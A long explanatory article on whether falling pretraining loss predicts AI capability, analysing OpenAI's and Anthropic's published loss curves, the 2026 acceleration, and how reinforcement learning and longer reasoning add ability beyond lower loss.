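Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models improved on eight tests as loss fell but stayed close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K. From those results alone, no one could have told that scores on these four would start to climb at a loss of 2.2 and not at 2.0 or 1.7. Scores stay at chance until loss falls to the threshold, so they fit any lower threshold equally well, including one below the irreducible loss. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

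The other methods need some sign of success. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing. Partial credit helps only if a model already gets part of the answer right. Patel and colleagues' statistics come closest to an early warning, because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of someone else's solution. But they require a known solution, which an unsolved research problem doesn't have.

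The experiments are also far smaller than today's largest training runs. Du and colleagues' largest run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest at Apple took about 3.6 × 10²². The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 2,000 times the first figure and 26,000 times the second. Within the tested range, and with the training text fixed, lower loss is a good guide to ability on tasks that models have begun to do. When every model still scores zero on a task, there is no curve to extend, so we can't tell from these studies whether success would come after one more halving, after five, or never.

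## What happened as the loss of leading models fell?

OpenAI's loss record covers much larger models than those experiments did and reports their loss alongside their capabilities. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased internal model. All the loss figures come from one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI had used this kind of test for some time. Public benchmarks have become unreliable because their questions, or close variants of them, may be in a model's training text. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, explains that OpenAI keeps its test code out of the training text so that a model can't lower its loss by memorizing the files.

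Pachocki wants developers to use loss, along with other measurements, to set common safety limits. A developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such limits are useful only if loss is related to what models can do.

### Abilities at each level of loss

The table lists the levels Pachocki describes, with the perplexity for each.

| Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Models or abilities |
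|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in mathematics and security |
| Near 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that Pachocki expects |

Loss fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. That fits Branwen's claim that the last reductions in loss matter most. Models were able to do research-level mathematics without predicting code almost perfectly.

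But Pachocki matched abilities to levels after the fact. On his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart. Only the last row is a forecast, and it can be checked against later models.

The levels also don't isolate the effect of loss. In Du and colleagues' experiments, every model trained on the same text, and none had later training that could have changed its scores. OpenAI's models differ in both their training text and their later training, and some with nearly equal loss have very different abilities. An ability that appeared near a loss of 0.76 may have needed that loss, the reinforcement learning of late 2026, or both.

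It is uncertain which model produced which result. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the chart's labels that the model that solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining.

### How much of the reducible loss is gone?

OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss for its test code, which is the data's most serious weakness for judging how far scaling can go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of GPT-4's reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

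The next table shows how this uncertainty affects compute estimates, assuming that reducible loss on this code falls as C^−0.15, as in the original Chinchilla fit, and that the training recipe stays the same.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Share removed by 0.76 | Compute needed for that fall | Further compute to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 25% | 6 times | 3 times |
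| 0.5 | 0.41 | 37% | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 48% | 74 times | 42 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 58% | 270 times | 730 times |

If the floor is 0.3, a developer at 0.76 could reach the next abilities on Pachocki's list with one moderately larger training run. If it is 0.65, the same step would take more than 700 times as much compute, which is more than seems feasible by 2030. The published losses fit either case, because they show only that the floor is below the lowest loss any of the models reached. Luo and colleagues' fits for code do not settle the matter either, since they gave floors of 0.22 and practically zero on different code.

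OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out code. The fall of 0.15 is still unlikely to be due to chance, because every model predicted the same tokens. Suppose two models' losses on a typical token differ by half a nat in either direction. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. Errors in code tend to cluster, so the real uncertainty would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger for chance to explain the fall. The small sample does make differences of a few thousandths hard to interpret, and one company's code may be unlike code elsewhere.

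### The bend in February 2026

Most of the fall since GPT-4 happened in less than a year. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the internal model. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the faster rate and around three years at the old rate.

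The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. The range is wide partly because the earlier decline wasn't steady. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart, and then hardly moved. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and o3, released 11 months later, about 0.902, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

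GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, interrupted the plateau with a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI's next models had higher losses, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, the company didn't return to about the same level until GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the fall after February 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached.

The loss fell with a gentler acceleration if we count only record lows. The record fell from 0.91 to 0.876 in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or about 0.017 a year. If GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.76, the record then fell about 0.07 a year until November 2026, four times as fast. Much of the acceleration's suddenness comes from OpenAI's decision to build smaller base models after GPT-4.5.

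### What could have bent the curve?

gw thinks a backlog of human research explains the bend, and bases this mostly on public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. On this view, the company fixed its pretraining problems, put two years of ordinary human research into one model, and then did several larger runs with computing power it had accumulated in the meantime.

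The dates are consistent with this account. gw puts GPT-6.2 Astra five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates of how long the largest training runs take are usually three to four months. gw calls the account the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR made a mistake by leaving it out of its analysis.

If gw is right, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up and larger runs have caught up with the available chips, since each can happen only once. It would perhaps slow to a rate somewhat above the old one. The post-February trend would then be a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

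**AI-assisted research.** If AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining, the decline could instead continue or get steeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this case for Anthropic's recent progress. It is harder to apply to the bend in OpenAI's curve because of the timing. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show up in finished models, so AI would have had to speed up OpenAI's research considerably by the autumn of 2025 to cause a bend in February 2026. AI assistance is therefore a better explanation for the later part of the decline than for its start.

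**More code in training.** The test consists entirely of code, so a developer can lower this loss by adding code to the training text, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka lists the amount of code among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

For a rough estimate, suppose OpenAI doubled the share of code without changing the total amount of text, and that only code helps to predict code. In the original Chinchilla fit, doubling the data shrinks the data term by 18%. That term makes up a little over half of the reducible loss when model size and data are balanced optimally, so the doubling would remove about a tenth of the reducible loss on code. Starting from GPT-4's level, the loss would fall by 0.06 nats if the irreducible loss is 0.3, or by 0.03 if it is 0.6. More code could therefore explain only a fifth to two fifths of the fall to 0.76.

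Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters among open-weight models. He took the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which had 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted for their different tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text hardly affected his main result, which was how fast benchmark scores rise at a given loss.

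This makes it less likely that OpenAI's whole curve reflects a preference for code. But the models differ more than a hundredfold in size, and larger models predict every kind of text better, so we should expect strong correlations. They can't show whether OpenAI changed its training mix in early 2026. Plotting the same models' loss on prose would be a much more direct check, because a shift toward code would bend the code curve but not the prose curve.

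Mowshowitz reports that Ord also worries that the chart's shape is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. He separately mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o.

A new tokenizer could hide progress in the flat part of the curve. If its tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.878 with GPT-4's tokens. The decline before 2026 would then have been faster than the chart shows, and the acceleration smaller. A tokenizer change could explain the 2026 fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with much shorter tokens.

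The four explanations can all be partly true. The most specific evidence is for the backlog of research and the larger runs that followed it, though it is circumstantial. OpenAI could narrow the choice considerably by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on prose in bits per byte.

### Why benchmark indices show no matching break

If loss measures intelligence, models' capabilities ought to have improved faster when loss began falling seven times as fast. Yet the trends in two indices that combine many benchmark results didn't change in early 2026. The indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), computed by Epoch AI, and METR's MCI.

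On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. A model's benchmark results depend on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens together, as when it reasons at length before answering. Benchmarks in both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so getting better at using them can raise the indices while the base model's loss barely changes. The balance between better prediction and better use of tokens has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

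Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 13 of those points might come from better use of tokens and 2 from lower loss. In 2026, 5 might come from better use of tokens and 10 from lower loss. The loss curve would bend sharply while the index continued in a straight line.

The record before 2026 fits this idea well. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, adds that the slope of the ECI's frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Those models' loss was almost flat at the time. About a year and a half later, loss began to fall faster, but benchmark scores did not accelerate.

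One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

METR's explanation requires a coincidence, which is its weak point. Progress in using tokens must have slowed in 2026 by about as much as progress from lower loss sped up, or the indices would have departed from their trend. A company might cause this by moving staff and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did so. The three researchers published their idea as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

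Another possibility is that loss and the indices use different scales. A fall of 0.1 nats need not correspond to the same number of ECI points at a loss of 0.9 as at 0.8. Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving the same models problems they must answer immediately, with no written reasoning. If the explanation is right, scores on those problems should have risen unusually fast in 2026.

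### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic answered OpenAI on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve, which begins with Claude 1 in 2023. The last three points are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model had a markedly lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, on the company's measure of overall ability.

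Each company measured loss on its own text, so readers can compare only the slopes. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is some of the best evidence about the bend. Anthropic also accelerated, though less than OpenAI, and it had no reported two-year pause to make up for. This suggests that OpenAI's recovery from its pause, which is gw's explanation, accounts for much of its bend, but that a cause common to both companies also contributed, possibly AI-assisted research or better hardware.

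METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores, according to a passage that dprkay quotes. The scores are from an internal version of the ECI, which rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. dprkay notes that the passage does not rule out a one-time jump in compute for a larger model. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic later had the same speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, when OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning.

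Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has reservations about basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's summary, he objects that a developer can shift the loss by changing the composition of the training or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit might push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As an extreme example of the first problem, Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model.

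OpenAI had less reason to manipulate the losses of its past models, because no limit existed when it trained them. Losses will be weaker evidence once limits exist.

### How much of the fall came from scale?

A lower loss can come from more training compute or from methods that use it better. Cotra combines the two into "effective compute", which is training compute times the "compute multipliers" that better methods provide, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale.

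If compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of the progress (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3), or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute two thirds (1 + 2 becomes 1 + 5). Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is also about 2.5 to 3 times.

Only rough estimates of OpenAI's compute are public. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-6 Astra about 9.4 × 10²⁶, or 47 times as much. If the training recipe were unchanged and Chinchilla's exponent held, the extra compute would cut the reducible loss to 55% of GPT-4's. The total loss would then fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.77 if the irreducible loss is 0.6, to 0.73 if it is 0.5, and to 0.64 if it is 0.3.

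Scale alone could therefore account for a fall to about 0.76 between 2023 and 2026, if GPT-6.2 Astra used a similar amount of compute. The predicted fall would be larger if the floor is much below 0.6. But OpenAI surely also improved its methods in those years, so some part of the calculation must be wrong. The floor may be higher than 0.6, or loss on this code may respond less to compute than the Chinchilla law implies. The compute estimate may also be too high for pretraining, since it includes later training. Without the actual figures, we can't tell from OpenAI's curve how much of the improvement came from scaling in the narrow sense.

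Anthropic's compute use more clearly suggests that progress came from better methods. In Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan says that most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only five times the estimate for GPT-4. With Chinchilla's exponent, five times the compute removes about 22% of the reducible loss. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that these models include some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

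Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. This is strong evidence against the view that the progress of 2026 came from ever larger training runs. It also favors the middle and wide senses of scaling over the narrow one, since better pretraining and reinforcement learning both count as algorithmic progress here.

Compute mattered even though the runs were small. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. That is less than 2% of the almost $10 billion that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments that made the final runs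 so efficient.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, so the rate for pretraining loss may be lower. OpenAI's curve suggests it was lower, at least until 2026. At sixfold a year, efficiency would have improved about 700-fold between GPT-4 and November 2026. Using Chinchilla's exponent, that gain and 47 times the compute should have cut the reducible loss to about a fifth of GPT-4's. Even with a floor of 0.6, loss would have fallen to 0.66, well below 0.76.

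Better training data may account for most of the improvement in methods. Patel and Han (September 2026) credit improvements in data with a 12.0-fold gain at small scale and changes to the model with a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Such a large role for data would help explain why loss on code and loss on prose might diverge, since selecting data means choosing what a model will predict well.

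However, small experiments can miss much of a method's value, because some methods help only at large scale. Chinchilla's recipe is an example. Suppose two developers start with the same billion-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens. As their compute grows, one follows the 2020 advice and spends most of the added compute on a larger model. The other follows Hoffmann and colleagues and increases model size and data in equal proportion.

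At the start, the two developers get the same results, so a test at that scale would show no gain from the better recipe. The original Chinchilla fit implies that after a hundredfold increase in compute, the developer with the old recipe needs about 3 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. After a 10,000-fold increase, the old recipe needs about 50 times as much. This gain can't be attributed to method or scale alone, because the developer gets it only by changing both.

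## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add that lower loss does not?

The loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

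Pretraining loss doesn't measure the progress a model makes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. For example, a model might try a mathematics problem 16 times and get 4 right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each answer is weighted by how far its score is from that average, so training raises the probability of every token in the four right answers with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of the tokens in the twelve wrong ones with a weight of 0.25.

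This procedure does not reward a model for predicting what a person would have written. The model's loss on human text may even rise, as it can after training only on correct proofs.

Models trained this way on hard problems also tend to write out more steps before they answer, because doing so often leads to a right answer. Part of the gain therefore appears only when the model has time to reason. Reasoning doesn't seem to improve prediction itself. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. This may be because much of the remaining loss comes from choices that reasoning can't determine, such as the name of a variable.

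### Equal losses, unequal scores

The clearest examples come from Kaplan's December article. The table uses the figures 机器之心 took from it. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies measured loss on different text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
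| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking these models by loss would put them in the wrong order. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The jump doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, because Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 143 and 147.

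Lower loss still helped, as GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without o1's long reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning time, because o1 and o3 had more of both.

Loss and score are also only loosely connected in Anthropic's 2026 models. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by only 4.8 points.

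Across all companies, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reasoning models may not explain the whole difference, because in a separate analysis Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before their release.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

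Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure. He took the 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 for which he had both a base model and an ECI score, and fitted

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models whose base models have equal losses, was estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of the overall pace (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov infers that a limit on how far loss can fall could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models.

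The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. Restricting the data to one developer's models could change the estimate considerably, although the estimate stayed within the error bars.

The release date is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over time. That includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also better example answers for models to imitate and training text that happens to resemble the benchmarks, so we can't attribute the 6.9 points to reinforcement learning alone.

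The figure could be too low or too high for closed models. It could be too low because all 19 models already reason, so the estimate leaves out the one-time gain from learning to reason. OpenAI's models made that change between GPT-4o and o3 and gained 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year. It could be too high because developers of open models can copy post-training methods that others have worked out, while the leading companies can't. Ivanov also doubts that the trend would hold under a cap, when post-training and reasoning time would be the only ways left to improve.

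The percentage also depends on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A point on the ECI may represent more ability at 150 than at 130, so half the points may not be half the progress.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can replace pretraining as a source of broad progress. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, he compared how much information each provides. He puts the maximum for pretraining at 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of training. When reinforcement learning scores an answer only as right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit for the entire attempt.

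An early version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. If each answer is graded only as right or wrong, the grade provides at most one bit of information, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour and a half. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

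An attempt scored pass-or-fail provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, the average is 0.08 bits, because the result is usually predictable. It therefore takes many attempts to turn a model that is usually right into one that is almost always right, as many jobs require.

Ord's figure of 3 bits per token overstates what pretraining teaches, because most of it is noise. Of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits of loss per token, only about 0.36 are reducible, according to the original fit. Counting only the reducible part shrinks the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning to a factor of roughly 3,600 for attempts of 10,000 tokens and 360,000 for attempts of a million tokens.

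Ord also cautions that partial credit can provide more than one bit of information, and that some bits matter more than others. For example, whether a proof is correct matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its depth, meaning that it can take a model very far on a narrow task, as with DeepMind's Go programs. But training on one Atari game usually made DeepMind's system worse at learning another. Ord therefore predicted that models would improve mainly on the tasks developers chose to train them on, with fewer surprising new abilities elsewhere.

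### Reinforcement learning curves level off

The best evidence on how reinforcement learning scales comes from a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the share they solved on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

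R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and is halfway between them after 1,000 GPU-hours, it solves 40% at that point. With B = 1, ten times more compute brings it to 56%, and another ten times to 59.6%.

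Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Most standard tricks they tested only changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, but using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculations raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

A ceiling that changes with numerical precision is a property of the method, much as a fitted irreducible loss can reflect the limits of the training recipe rather than the entropy of the text. Each curve also applies to one model and one set of problems. The curve must eventually flatten because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but a developer can then switch to harder ones.

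Scaling reinforcement learning also worked better on a larger base model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore strengthen each other, so a developer that stopped improving its base models would probably gain less from post-training too.

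*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading too much into the shape of these curves. It shows mathematically that the same training process can look like an S-curve or like a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute. In the example above, the model solves 33% of the problems after 500 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000 and 47% after 2,000. On that scale, these points lie on a straight line that would reach 60% at 8,000 GPU-hours and keep rising, while the S-curve reaches only 56% there. In the paper's experiments, how well early results predicted later ones varied with the training problems and the kind of test.

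Compute for reinforcement learning has also been growing from a very small base, and that pace can't last. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting there could increase reinforcement learning compute 27-fold before it matched pretraining. OpenAI used up much of that kind of room when it increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, which it released four months apart. Once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. If that budget grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

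The METR researchers' explanation of the benchmark indices is right only if gains from token use slowed around the start of 2026. They would have slowed then if the inexpensive increases in reinforcement learning had run out. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to test whether they did.

### More time per answer

Developers can also use more compute on each answer without further training, by letting a model reason for longer or try many times. How much this helps depends on whether anything can check the result. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it in 1,000. If a program can recognize the right answer, this model is nearly as good as one that always solves the problem, though it uses much more compute.

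Without a checker, the model has to choose among its own answers, for example by taking the most common one. This works if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones. But if it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more attempts make it more likely to choose that answer.

Longer reasoning also uses extra compute every time the model is used, while pretraining uses compute only once. On one set of tests, METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, most of them probably input that the model reread at each step. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half.

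### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

In Pachocki's view, modern methods mostly harness what pretraining produced. This implies that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and low loss remains essential. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, a developer could reach human-level AI with a base model whose loss is much further above the irreducible floor.

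Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds at least once in 1,024 tries, it arguably had the ability before reinforcement learning made success more common. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, before and after training them on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training made the models more consistent and less varied. They usually did better on the first attempt than the base models but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

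By contrast, on BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved, the larger model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

In Cheng and colleagues' explanation of both results, reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies and doesn't have to create new ones. If only one strategy solves a problem and the model tries it once in 1,000 attempts on average, the model has a 64% chance of using that strategy at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance rises to nearly 100% if training makes the strategy ten times more common, and falls to 10% if training makes it ten times rarer.

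They also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model used 2.66 strategies per question on average, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of 16.

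A sample of 16 answers is too small to prove that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

This account also helps explain how reinforcement learning can improve a model so much with so little information. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on the smaller model took 7,400 steps. With their standard 768 attempts per step, right-or-wrong scores would provide at most 5.7 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. This is far too little to teach a model chemistry or law, but it may be plenty for choosing among methods the model learned in pretraining.

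The distinction between creating an ability and drawing one out stops being useful for long tasks, though. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the base model would get each one right 90% of the time, it would complete the proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, so in practice it can't do the proof. Reinforcement learning that made each step reliable would therefore give the model a new practical ability without teaching it any new steps.

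In closed domains, reinforcement learning can build ability almost from nothing. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Language models need pretraining first because a model that wrote random text would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce.

### The skeptics' case in 2024 and now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, wrote on their blog AI Snake Oil in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly what this reference calls human-level AI). They argued that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities users care about, which follow no such law. They added that if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.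 They also thought companies were already using all the readily available text, and that synthetic data was good for filling specific gaps but not for replacing human text in bulk.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks weaker now. They thought scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over. The largest known training run has since grown more than twentyfold, and Raschka takes OpenAI's loss figures to confirm that pretraining has not plateaued. They also doubted that models could go much beyond their training examples, which is hard to maintain now that models have solved open problems in mathematics, since no training text contained the solutions.

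Their point about loss and ability still holds. The progress of 2026 doesn't refute their conclusion about scaling in the narrow sense, because it didn't come from such scaling alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for one exception, the kind of self-play that trained AlphaZero. They suggested it might work for writing code but expected few other fields to allow it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is similar, and it has succeeded in programming and mathematics. These are only two fields, but they are unusually important for AI research.

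In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a potentially superintelligent entity. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more about the technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. They now see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

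This objection is stronger than the one from 2024 because it follows from how the training works. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and attempts at a problem help most when something can pick out the good ones. No program can score a choice of research question. The size of the gap is less certain because the estimate rests partly on early results that the three plan to update with better models.

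### What might be missing?

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling matter more because he did so much to promote it. In a November 2025 interview, he said that AI was returning to an age of research and that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but makes a worse engineer than a classmate who practiced for 100. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

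Developments over the next year partly supported his view. Kaplan's disclosures indicate that research on better methods produced much of the progress, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit the comparison with the student. Mathematics training improved mathematics in both of their models, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse, even though they had trained on identical problems. However, these models were small and their training runs were short. Scaling also kept working during the return to research, with OpenAI's loss falling fastest in the year after he spoke.

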